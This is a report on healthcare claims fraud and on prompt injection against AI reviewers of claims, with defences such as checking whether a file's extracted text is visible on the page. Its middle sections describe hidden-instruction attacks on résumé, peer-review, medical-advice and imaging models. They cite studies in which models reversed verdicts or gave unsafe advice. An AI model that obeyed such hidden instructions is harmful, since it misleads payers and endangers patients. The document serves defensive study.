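The nurse practitioner in the skin graft case allegedly billed an average of more than $1 million per patient. Many of her patients were dying. According to the indictment, she had grafts placed on infected wounds and on wounds that had already healed, without first trying or confirming conservative treatment. She also allegedly falsified records to make the grafts appear to meet Medicare's requirements.

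Of the big 2026 cases, this one comes closest to the problem of a steered reviewer, because whoever forges such a record works backwards from the coverage rule. If the rule requires failed conservative treatment, the note will describe it. A model may catch contradictions left by a careless forger, such as a wound that shrinks between visits while the grafts get bigger, or a nurse's entry that describes the wound as healed. But if the forger is careful, the record will support every condition, and the model will correctly report that the file meets the rule. Records that the payer obtains from someone else, such as the patient's hospice, would be more useful here than a second reading of the same file.

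In January 2026, CMS also cut Medicare's payment for these grafts to $127 per square centimetre, which makes exaggeration less profitable even when the paperwork is convincing.

In the California pharmacy case, the state suspended prior authorization while it moved its Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, to a new payment system for drugs. The defendants allegedly used the gap to bill tens of millions of dollars a month for medically unnecessary drugs, including over-the-counter vitamin tablets. A payer that plans to approve everything during a software failure, as Innovaccer did in Ohio, should expect someone to exploit the lack of review.

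### Stolen identities

The organisation in Operation Gold Rush allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies, many already able to bill Medicare, and installed straw owners. It then submitted claims using the stolen identities and medical information of more than a million Americans. Analysts spotted the billing, and Medicare paid only about $41 million, but private insurers that supplement Medicare paid roughly $900 million. A payer that relies on another payer's decision also repeats its mistakes, so it should know how quickly it would learn of a correction.

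A reviewing model has little to detect in such a case. The patient exists, the Medicare number is valid and the company is enrolled. The diagnosis can also be right if the claim uses stolen medical information.

Thieves can also use a clinician's identity. A medical office manager in California allegedly forged the signatures of four providers on orders for laboratory tests. The laboratory billed $9.1 million for the tests and received $2.1 million. The patients had given no samples, and some were dead. Software that compares files could detect an identical signature on hundreds of forms, but a forger can vary the signature. One of the four providers eventually learned that hundreds of orders carried his name. Regularly sending each clinician a list of the orders in their name, at an address the payer has verified, might reveal such forgeries sooner without any document analysis.

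### Where AI has turned up

The clearest evidence of AI-fabricated records comes from guilty pleas over Minnesota's Housing Stabilization Services, a now-closed Medicaid programme that paid providers to help people with disabilities find and keep a home. Two men from Philadelphia took about $3.5 million for services they never provided to some 230 people, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026). When insurers asked for evidence, the men made up emails about their clients and used ChatGPT to write client notes. One invented employees to sign the notes, according to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes*, and the other had generally kept no notes. Four more men admitted in July 2026 to a similar fraud involving about 350 clients and $2.2 million, according to the Justice Department's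 *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*.

In all of these cases, the bills came first, and the ChatGPT records followed when an insurer asked questions. Someone who had treated nobody used to have to write hundreds of plausible notes to meet a request for records. With a language model, this takes minutes, so a complete set of notes is now weaker evidence that care took place. The official accounts omit how investigators established that the notes were false and whether any insurer's software had accepted them.

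People fabricated records long before they had AI, and many still do so without it. Another Minnesota defendant allegedly billed for in-person help while the client was in residential drug treatment, and falsified case notes to match. According to the Justice Department's *2026 Minnesota HCF Case Summaries* (2026), the programme paid about $5.2 million of her $5.3 million in claims. The summary does not mention AI, and none of the charges described here mention instructions hidden from human readers.

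Two other cases involve allegedly fake recordings of patients' consent. In 2025, prosecutors in Chicago charged five people over a $703 million scheme in which some allegedly used AI to make recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. Medicare and private Medicare plans paid about $418 million. In 2026, the same office charged a man over $342 million in bills for Covid test kits that patients neither requested nor received, of which $240 million was paid. He allegedly gave laboratories fake recordings of consent that his source had told him were generated by AI. If a payer's system transcribes such a recording, the model receives only the words, without any clues in the voice that the recording is fake.

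Neither national announcement mentions an AI-made scan or wound photograph. The evidence on images comes from other kinds of insurance, and much of it is opinion. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 claims managers at property, casualty, life and reinsurance companies and at outside administrators. Of these managers, 98% agreed that AI editing tools are fuelling a rise in fraud with digital media, and 99% said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. Only 32% felt very confident that they could recognise a deepfake. Two thirds thought such fraud often goes undetected, which no manager can verify. Verisk sells anti-fraud software, and it didn't survey health insurers.

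*Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note from the law firm Debevoise, shows how AI can make minor car or water damage look expensive. In Britain, the insurer Aviva detected £233 million in bogus claims in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva*. That entry, a machine-written summary of news about accident claims, links the whole sum to AI but gives no figure for the claims that involved it.

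Insurers' response to fraud could also hurt honest claimants. Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting and denying legitimate claims. In Verisk's separate survey of 1,000 consumers, 36% said they worried that an insurer might deny a genuine claim after mistaking the documents for fakes.

### The dispute over AI notes and codes

Clinicians also use AI openly to write notes and suggest billing codes, and payers and providers disagree about whether anything is wrong with this. Suppose a doctor sees a patient about diabetes, changes a blood pressure tablet and talks about a kidney test. Before she had an ambient scribe, she would have typed "diabetes stable, continue" and billed for a simple visit. The scribe's note lists three conditions and a change of medicine, so the coding tool suggests billing for a more expensive visit, even though the patient got the same care.

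Payers see the higher bills as inflation, because the same doctors are treating the same patients in the same way. They can also point to the Vohra allegations as an example of how software settings can affect billing when they apply to every visit. A coding tool might prompt for only the details that move a visit into a higher billing category, and few clinicians have time to question the prompts.

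Providers reply that the old bill was the wrong one. They say the doctor managed three conditions but was underpaid because she was too busy to document it. Payers deny claims for incomplete documentation, so it is hard for them to object when providers fill in what was missing.

A rise in average billing could reflect either better documentation or false notes. A better test would have independent coders assign billing codes to a sample of visits from saved recordings, without seeing the bills. If they reach the higher code, the documentation has improved, and the dispute is about what payers should pay for a visit. If the note contains advice that nobody gave, it is false, whether a person or a model wrote it. Physical examinations need more care because a doctor can listen to a heart without saying so. An examination that can't be heard on the recording is a reason to ask the doctor about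 it, but doesn't prove that the note is false.

A reviewing model with access only to the note can't settle this, because it can only confirm that the three conditions appear there, and the scribe has already ensured that they do.

Some payers also have mixed interests. The government pays private Medicare plans more for members with serious diagnoses, so when a doctor's note lists more diagnoses, the plan may owe the doctor more but also receive more from the government. A regulator could compare how hard the plan challenges added diagnoses when they raise the doctor's bill and when they raise the government's payment.

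### A proposal to check every claim

In *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud*, Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that health payers should borrow their defences from banks. To illustrate the threat, the Stanford University team had ChatGPT fill in the standard claim form with made-up data. They also cite security vendors' growth figures, such as a 1,100% rise in deepfake fraud in North America, but that figure isn't specific to health claims.

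The plan has three layers. The first checks identity. The payer continuously verifies licences, exclusion lists and practice addresses, and whoever submits a claim has to log in with stronger credentials. The second layer assumes each claim is fraudulent until shown otherwise. Software checks the claim against a machine-readable version of the provider's contract and against basic clinical logic, such as whether the facility is licensed for the operation. The third looks for patterns before payment, including sudden surges and networks of companies at one address, and lets payers share what they find.

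Judged against the prosecuted cases, the plan looks strongest where the fraud leaves traces outside the file. Claims for impossible therapy hours or for sessions during a hospital stay should fail the second or third layer. Identity checks might not have stopped the Gold Rush organisation, which bought companies that Medicare had already accepted, unless the payer rechecked ownership whenever a company was sold. A licensed nurse with real patients and well-made false records could pass the first two layers. In the nurse's case, the government's analysts first noticed a national spike in payments for grafts.

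CMS is already building part of the first layer. In June 2026 it announced a claims system with electronic attestation, identity verification and checks on the internet address used to log in.

Much of the harm would fall on honest providers, mainly through false alarms, which Amador Medina and colleagues call the most significant operational risk. If a payer received a million claims a month and 0.5% were fraudulent, a screen that caught 80% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest claims would stop 4,000 fraudulent claims and 19,900 honest ones. About five out of six flagged claims would be honest. At 15 minutes of staff time for each reply, honest providers would spend nearly 5,000 hours a month responding. If 3% of claims were fraudulent, honest claims would still make up about 45% of those flagged.

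That work would come on top of existing reviews. Doctors already complete about 40 prior authorization requests a week, which take them and their staff roughly 13 hours, according to an American Medical Association survey that the Stanford team cites. Late payment could hurt a small practice more than the paperwork does. Patients might struggle with digital identity checks, particularly older and poorer ones, who are less likely to have a smartphone or home internet.

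The team's remedies include conservative thresholds at first, quick appeals, published error rates and human review before any decision that affects access to care. The team would also exempt providers with a good record from the extra scrutiny. That would spare many honest practices, but providers could also use false files to earn the exemption, as they could with WISeR's gold card.

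## Whether hidden instructions occur and whether models follow them

None of the fraud charges described so far accuses anyone of putting an instruction to a language model into a claim, so they include no confirmed case of prompt injection in health insurance. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because prosecutors usually depend on a payer noticing something. A payer will notice a hidden instruction only if someone compares the text its software extracted with the page a person would see. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, illustrates the threat to hospitals with an invented example in which a typed request makes a model list patients with HIV.

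Real cases from other fields help show whether people put hidden instructions in documents they submit for their own benefit, and whether models follow those instructions.

### Résumés, court filings and research papers

The largest count comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for hidden text that seemed meant to sway a screening system.

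Their detector first uses simple rules to pick out text in the file that a person looking at the page would be unlikely to see. GPT-5 then receives only those passages and classifies each as a deliberate manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover from a template.

To estimate the detector's precision, the team ran a second detector on part of the collection and checked samples by hand. Both detectors flagged the same 517 résumés, and all 100 inspected were genuine cases. The main detector alone flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 inspected were genuine. Applying those rates to all 793 résumés that the main detector flagged gives about 683 genuine cases, a precision of 86.1%.

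Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but the true share could be slightly below 1% or several times higher. The 2,030 flagged résumés include false alarms. At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 of them are genuine, or 0.9% of the collection. Zhang and colleagues also inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the cleared résumés, or some 1,800, could still contain hidden content.

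More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement, but no instructions. The researchers call this "data injection" and count it as a form of prompt injection. Under the narrower definition, which requires an instruction, only 9.5% of the flagged résumés in one of the study's two datasets and 4.3% in the other qualify. That is about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 overall.

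A payer should care about hidden false statements as well as hidden commands. A filter that looks for commands would miss a hidden line falsely stating that a patient had completed months of physical therapy. Such a line would also be a fabricated record, placed where the clinician cannot see it.

The practice is older than language models. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023. In the early years, applicants were probably trying to fool ordinary keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. In the other dataset, the share also fell, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés kept growing because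 more people applied.

The study doesn't show whether any of this worked. The researchers had no data on who got an interview, and they chose not to try attacks on live hiring systems.

A court filing is closer to a medical claim, because the person who submits it certifies that it is made in good faith and can face penalties if it is not. On August 6, 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, for hiding instructions to AI systems in his filings. The hidden text told any AI system that read the filing to side with Elliott and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length.

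*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge found the hidden instructions when he noticed unusual blank space while reading the case file on paper. His court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions affected no ruling. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems because some orders consisted of the single word "denied" and he wanted to know whether anyone had read his arguments. The judge did not believe him. Elliott had hidden text again after an order specifically warned him against it, and once more on the morning of the hearing. He described the later messages as a joke.

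Connecticut's new court rules on AI deal with unreliable output, such as invented citations, and don't mention manipulated input, so the judge relied on the court's inherent authority and the duty of candour. He compared the hidden text to a message to the court that the other side can neither see nor answer, and he treated the hiding itself as evidence of malicious purpose. The penalty was mild. Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically.

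Bush and Gray write that this appears to be the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. A Brazilian tribunal had imposed a harsher penalty in May 2026, when it fined two lawyers 10% of the claim and referred them for discipline over hidden instructions aimed at the court's AI system. The risk of losing their licences, which doctors also face, evidently did not deter these two lawyers.

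Researchers have also hidden instructions in manuscripts submitted to academic journals and conferences, which ask other experts to review them before publication. Some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot, and some authors have anticipated this. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a report in *Nature* that authors had embedded hidden instructions asking for positive reviews. Such reports show that this happens, but not how often. The paper adds that many conferences and publishers did not explicitly class it as misconduct, so the authors may have thought they risked little.

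### Verdicts on medical manuscripts

Peer review is also the closest tested equivalent of claims review, because in both the model reads a long technical document and recommends approval or rejection. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) used four commercial models to review 180 manuscripts on critical care and cardiology in July and August 2025.

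Each model first reviewed a clean copy of a manuscript and recommended accepting or rejecting it. The team then hid a request for the opposite verdict in the manuscript and asked again from a different account. The models reversed 608 of their 720 recommendations (84.4%). In a third round, the team told the models to ignore and report any recommendation in the manuscript, but 553 of the 720 recommendations (76.8%) still differed from the original.

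Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning makes no meaningful difference, but their detailed results are more encouraging for payers. The models had accepted most of the clean manuscripts, so most of the hidden requests asked for a rejection. A dishonest provider wants to turn a refusal into an approval, and only 77 of the 720 tests were in that direction.

| Model (year of release) | All verdicts reversed | Reversed despite a warning | Rejections turned into acceptances | The same, despite a warning |
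|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 83% | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 100% | 99% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 98% | 86% | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 57% | 39% | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| All four | 84% | 77% | 58 of 77 | 31 of 77 |

In these 77 tests, the warning cut the share of reversals from 75% to 40%. That reduction is useful, but no payer could rely on a system that fails 40% of the time. The sample is small, and each model reviewed each version only once. The team did not rerun the clean manuscripts, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed by chance.

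Noticing a hidden instruction did not reliably stop a model from following it. With the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the instruction in 61% of the manuscripts but reversed 99% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4 pointed it out in nearly all of them but still reversed 39% of its verdicts. Auditors should therefore check a model's recommendation even when the model has reported a hidden instruction.

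Injected text can also change what a model finds in a document. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used one urology paper and three altered versions with deliberate errors in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three small models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, reviewed every version 30 times under each condition. Hidden text that praised the paper and recommended acceptance raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100%.

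The same text made the models worse at spotting errors, although it did not mention errors. They found all the planted errors in the methods section in 56% of reviews before the injection and 26% after it. This suggests that hidden text could make a payer's model less reliable even if it only lists facts and someone else makes the recommendation, although the result comes from a single paper and older models.

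Two of the three models still accepted every manipulated manuscript when told to be strict. The third, GPT-4o mini, accepted almost none, but it recommended only minor revisions to all of them and gave them higher scores.

Zhu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini from August 2025, on 1,441 papers from two AI conferences. General instructions to be favourable had only minor effects on its ratings, but instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form changed both the ratings and the weaknesses it listed. A payer that tests its system only with general commands could therefore overestimate how safe the system is.

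### Whether the route matters

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, found an even higher success rate of 94.4%, but their experiment is less like claims review. They simulated patients asking a chatbot for medical advice, and a program added hidden instructions to the patients' messages.

The study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, included 216 conversations in 12 clinical scenarios. Half were controls with no added text. The models gave the unsafe advice that the attacker wanted in 102 of the 108 conversations with added text and in four of the controls. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every conversation with added text, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. Claude 3 Haiku refused every time when the drug was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, and the patient was pregnant.

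In October 2025 the team tried that scenario on three leading models, with the instructions added to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None recommended it without the added text. Larger and newer models were clearly not immune, but five attempts per model give only a rough estimate of the rate. A model that recommended the drug 60% of the time would still do so in all five attempts in about one in 13 such tests.

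A provider normally controls only the attachment, not the message that the payer's software sends to the model. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares attacks in the message with attacks in an accompanying document. Most of its 9,697 medical test items are harmless or borderline questions, and 1,226 are attacks. In 644 of the attacks, the injected instruction is part of the user's question. In the other 582, it is in a reference document that the model receives with the question, such as a false update to a treatment guideline.

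The team ran 131 of the attacks on each of 13 openly available models from 2023 to 2025. Another language model graded the answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Without added defences, attacks through the question produced answers graded 3 or 4, meaning severe harm, in 64% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks through a document did so in 1.6% to 64% of cases.

Those lower figures understate the risk, because the document attacks still led to at least moderate harm in 53% to 92% of cases. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, gave severely harmful answers in only 1.6% of cases but at least moderately harmful answers in 59%. The grades measure danger to a patient who follows the advice, but if a payer's model reports a failed trial electrode as successful, the payment is wrong however a clinician would grade the harm. The 53% to 92% range is therefore the better guide for payers, although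 neither set of figures measures payment errors directly.

Medical training did not make models safer. MMed-Llama-3-8B and two versions of Meditron, the three models with the most severe harm from documents (between 53% and 64%), were all medically tuned. They are fairly old, which may explain part of the result, but a supplier's description of its model as "medical" is no evidence that the model resists manipulation.

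The absolute rates may be too high. The team's software could not parse about 27% of the grading model's judgments on attacks, and the team counted all of those as unsafe. The test also ensured that the model received the manipulated document, whereas a model searching a large library might never find it. That condition is realistic for a payer, since the provider sends the attachment and the payer's software passes it to the model.

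### Injected text in images

Claims often include scans and photographs, and many models now read images as well as text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, skin photographs and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, text in the image or the accompanying prompt told the model to report healthy tissue.

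All four models missed many more cancers with the injected text than without it. The miss rate rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. The rates without injected text matter too, because a model that misses a sixth or more of visible cancers on clean images is a poor judge of medical need even if nobody attacks it.

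A provider seeking payment would more often want a model to report disease that isn't there. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested this with surgical videos. They showed four models ten clips without bleeding and added text that falsely reported it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was correct 90% of the time without the false text and 67% with it. Qwen 2.5-VL, released the same year, fell from 70% to 3%.

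The researchers also showed the models clips that did contain bleeding and asked them to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before reaching a conclusion. False text saying there was no bleeding corrupted those intermediate answers as well as the conclusion. A clinician who checked only the model's written reasoning might find it consistent and never look at the clip.

Their scenario involves an intruder who tampers with a hospital's video feed. In a claim, the provider supplies the image and needs no break-in.

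### When several people try it

These experiments mostly test one manipulated document at a time. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when competing candidates also manipulate their documents. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an added sentence that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to favour them.

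When all ten candidates had the same experience and only one résumé contained an instruction, that résumé rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o mini. Praise worked about as well as an instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2 but hardly at all on GPT-4o mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates added the same sentence, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it had almost vanished once about 80% of them had added it.

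Payers can't rely on that effect. Manipulated résumés compete with each other because only one candidate can rank first. But a payer normally compares each request with a coverage rule, so it could approve every manipulated file it receives.

The team also mixed five candidates with ten years of experience and five who had only five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. Their figures support this for injected praise, but not for injected orders to DeepSeek-V3.2. When a less experienced candidate's résumé contained such an order, it rose by an average of 6.5 places and improved its position in 93% of rounds. Weaker candidates start lower and have more room to rise, which explains some of the gain. This result should still worry payers most, because providers with weak requests have the most reason to cheat.

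### What the figures mean for current models

None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026, so a payer can't assume that its current model will fail 84% or 94% of the time. There are some signs of progress. In the surgical study, injected text in the prompt cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 45%, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 74% to 26%. GPT-5-mini largely resisted general instructions to write a good review. But 45% is still poor, and GPT-5 recommended thalidomide all five times.

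Developers sometimes publish their own figures on resistance to prompt injection when they release a model. A payer should ask its supplier for the figure for the exact version in use and find out what the test involved. A model may resist commands on a web page but fail when the injected text looks like part of a clinic note. Results depend on whether the testers could adjust their attack after each failure, and on whether the developer's additional filters, which the payer's supplier may not use, were switched on.

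The number of attempts also matters. If an injected file has a 5% chance of success and each attempt is independent, a provider who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, so a model with a low failure rate in a single-attempt test would protect Medicare less than that rate suggests. However, the contractor receives a copy of the file with each attempt, so an alert contractor would have 20 chances to notice the hidden instructions.

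### How far this carries over to claims

Job applicants and providers have similar opportunities, because both know that software may read what they send and both control its wording. Providers have a stronger financial motive, since one approval can bring in thousands of dollars and a provider can submit hundreds of requests. They also have less reason to doubt that a model will read the file. Elliott was guessing about the court, but CMS has announced that WISeR uses AI and has named the companies.

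Hiding instructions is riskier for a medical provider than for a job applicant. An applicant who gets caught usually loses one job opportunity. A provider submits requests under a registered identity and can go to prison for fraud, as the Illinois doctor Mona Ghosh did. The payer keeps the file, so an injected instruction remains available as evidence for years. A doctor can call an exaggerated note a mistake or a difference of clinical opinion, but a hidden instruction to a model is hard to explain as an accident.

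A dishonest provider weighing the options would probably forge a record rather than hide instructions in one, because a forged record can fool both a clinician and the model. The men in Minnesota who used ChatGPT to write client notes, for example, had no need to manipulate the insurer's software.

Not everyone who hides instructions weighs the options first. Elliott kept hiding text after a judge told him to stop, and the Brazilian lawyers risked their careers. An injected instruction may also appeal to people who would never forge a medical record, because it leaves the clinical facts true. A doctor who believes that a payer's software wrongly refuses her patients' claims might see injection as self-defence, much as Elliott claimed to be checking on a court that ignored him. This is speculation about motives, but the people who try prompt injection may not be the ones who already commit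 fraud.

However, a registered identity deters less than it appears to, because the person responsible for a manipulated file may be using someone else's name, as in the cases of alleged forged signatures and straw owners.

Coded fields limit the damage somewhat. If ordinary software checks these fields without using the model, text in a clinic note cannot make an invalid Medicare number valid or add a procedure to the list of covered services. But coded fields offer no protection where the decision depends on free text, as it does for the spinal cord stimulator.

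Later audits can catch what the model missed if the auditor reads the original file instead of the model's summary. But audits cover only a sample of decisions, and a provider with a WISeR exemption rarely has to send files.

Faxing still gives payers some protection from hidden instructions, because a fax transmits only a picture of each page. Text that exists only in the electronic file does not reach the payer. That protection will shrink as providers move to electronic attachments, and it never applied to visible instructions.

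These differences suggest that injected instructions are rarer in claims than in résumés, and probably much rarer than fabricated records. Even at a low rate, a large payer could receive them regularly. If one attachment in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction, as in the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, a payer that received a million attachments a month would get about 700 with hidden instructions. If heavier penalties deterred 99 out of 100 people who would otherwise send them, the payer would still get about seven a month.

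How much payers lose to those files depends mainly on who reads them. If a clinician reads the notes before every approval, an injected instruction also has to get past a person, whom it was not written to deceive. If approvals go out automatically, the model's resistance to such instructions may be the only safeguard before payment, and the experiments give little reason to rely on it alone. Two payers with the same model and equally honest providers could therefore lose very different amounts.

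A payer can measure how often hidden instructions occur in its own claims, instead of estimating the rate from other industries, by scanning the years of electronic attachments it already holds for text that a reader would not see. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their detector needs about 75 hours and $20 to scan roughly 200,000 résumés. Medical files are longer and messier, so scanning them would take longer, cost more and produce more false alarms.

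## Checking documents before the model reads them

A payer that can scan its old attachments for hidden text can run the same check on new ones as they arrive. The check has to come early, because turning a file into text for the model destroys most of the evidence that a reader couldn't see some of that text. For the spinal cord stimulator request, the route from upload to model could look like this:

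1. The payer's software stores the surgeon's file exactly as it arrived and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. On a machine isolated from the payer's other systems, the software opens a copy and makes an image of every page as a person would see it.
3. Separately, it extracts all the text in the file.
4. It compares the two and marks any text that is in the file but not on the page.
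5. It builds a plain copy for the model, without scripts, embedded files or metadata (data about the file, such as its author and creation date).
6. It logs everything it marked or removed, then passes the plain copy to the model or holds the file.

A payer that extracts a document's text and then screens it for suspicious wording will miss many hidden instructions. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) gave a screening program called PromptGuard only the extracted text of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions, and it caught about a quarter of them. PromptGuard could check the wording, but the extracted text didn't show that the instructions were invisible to a human reader.

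### Comparing the page with the text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a free program that makes this comparison. The program divides a document into blocks of text and looks for wording that resembles known injected instructions. When it finds some, it makes an image of the small area of the page that the block occupies and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from pictures. If OCR can't find the suspicious words in that area, the program reports them. The area has to be small because the same words might appear openly elsewhere on the page.

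The method doesn't require knowing how the author hid the text. Murray made 26 test files that hid an instruction in various ways, and the program found it in every file.

Payers, however, would need to change the first step so that the program compares every block. Its default list has ten phrases, mostly about peer review and hiring. A hidden false statement about treatment would match none of them, so the program would never compare that block with the page. Comparing every block takes more computing and produces more false alarms, because any OCR error can then look like hidden text.

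Medical files also contain hidden text for a legitimate reason. When a clinic scans a page, its software often stores an invisible layer of text behind the image so that staff can search the document. If the scan is clean, the payer's OCR produces the same text as the hidden layer. But if the page has been faxed twice, the clinic's software may have misread "50%" as "80%", and the payer's OCR may detect no text at all. The check then reports hidden text in a file that nobody has tampered with.

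One remedy is to ignore the text stored in the file and give the model only what the payer's own OCR reads from the page images. Text that a person can't see then rarely reaches the model. But OCR makes mistakes, even on electronic notes whose stored text was perfect. A lost decimal point or a missing "no" can change a medical finding. It may be better to use OCR text for scanned pages and keep the original text of electronic pages wherever it matches the image.

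### Error rates and cost

The published results look good, but none comes from tests on medical records. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also built a detector that combines a PDF's internal structure with its text, and tested it on one-page PDFs they had generated themselves. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested a set of simple filters on 104 invented résumés.

| Detector | Honest files flagged | Manipulated files missed |
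|---|---|---|
| Murray | 3 of 3,257 conference papers (0.09%) | 0 of 113 real files |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian | 78 of 1,946 generated PDFs (4.0%) | 2 of 973 (0.2%) |
| Barach | 0 of 32 invented résumés | 4 of 72 (5.6%) |

Most of the 113 real files came from web searches for phrases like those on the program's own list, so Murray's perfect score on them is weak evidence that the program would catch hidden text with other wording. The conference papers are a fairer test of false alarms. All three false alarms came from OCR failures, two on non-English characters and one on very small print. A payer's faxes would cause many more such failures.

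Thienpreecha and Subramanian excluded scanned documents and didn't test the detector against attackers who adapt to it. They tested it on types of concealment that they had left out of its training. For one type, it rated the manipulated file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. They also found that a simple word-counting model scored perfectly on their main test, partly because it had learned to spot markers that their software left in the manipulated files. If a supplier reports a perfect score, a payer should ask whether its detector learned to spot similar markers in the test files.

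A small difference in the false alarm rate has a large effect on staff workload. Suppose a payer receives a million attachments a month, and 700 contain hidden instructions, the rate in the résumé study. Suppose also that the program catches all 700 and that each flag takes five minutes to check. At Murray's rate, there would be about 920 false alarms, and checking all the flags would take 135 hours a month. At the 4% rate, there would be about 40,000 false alarms and 3,400 hours of work, and only one flag in 58 would be real. If only seven attachments contained hidden instructions, fewer than 1% of the flags would be real even at Murray's rate.

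Computing costs much less than staff time. Murray's program took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, so about 26 such laptops running day and night could check a million similar files a month. Zhang and colleagues built two résumé detectors. The slower one, which uses a vision model to compare pages against text, would cost about $13,400 for a million files.

### Converting every file to one plain form

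Each file format has its own places for content that a reader doesn't see. If the payer converts every attachment to one form, such as a page image with plain text beside it, its staff only have to test one kind of input to the model.

The conversion should drop scripts and other active content, which threaten the payer's computers more than the model. It should also drop comments, old revisions and metadata from the model's copy, but the payer should keep them in the original because a fraud investigator may need them. For example, the metadata might show that someone created a "2024" therapy note the day after the payer asked for it.

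Conversion can also damage genuine evidence. If a table of pain scores loses its column headings, the model may not be able to distinguish scores taken before the trial electrode from those taken after. Payers should test the converter on ordinary clinic notes as well as on manipulated files.

The file a payer treats as the original may already be a converted copy. Many providers send claims through clearinghouses, companies that translate and forward them. According to HHS, clearinghouses handle 90% of the conversion from paper to electronic formats. If a page is missing or garbled, an auditor may need the clearinghouse's copy to find out where the error occurred.

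### A design for auditing grant reviews

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a more complete version of this process for public agencies that use language models to help score research proposals. These agencies are in a similar position to payers, since the people who want the money write the documents that the model reads. The agency wants to keep its scoring instructions secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, but rejected applicants want proof that it followed its declared procedure.

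When a proposal arrives, the software records a hash of the original file. It then reads every layer of the file, including comments, metadata and revision history, and converts the proposal to a standard form that keeps only the readable text and section structure. It also records a hash of the converted version. An auditor with the original can repeat the conversion and check that the second hash matches, as long as the converter always produces the same output from the same file.

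Next, the software screens for signs of injection, such as phrases that address the evaluator, invisible characters, unusual amounts of blank space and instructions in the metadata. It records what it finds in a "sanitization report" that stays with the evaluation, so it never cleans a file silently. Bicakci also proposes scoring suspected injection as an attribute of the evaluation but gives no scale or threshold. A payer that adopted the idea would have to keep this score separate from the medical question, because the patient may need the stimulator even if someone in the billing office tampered with her file.

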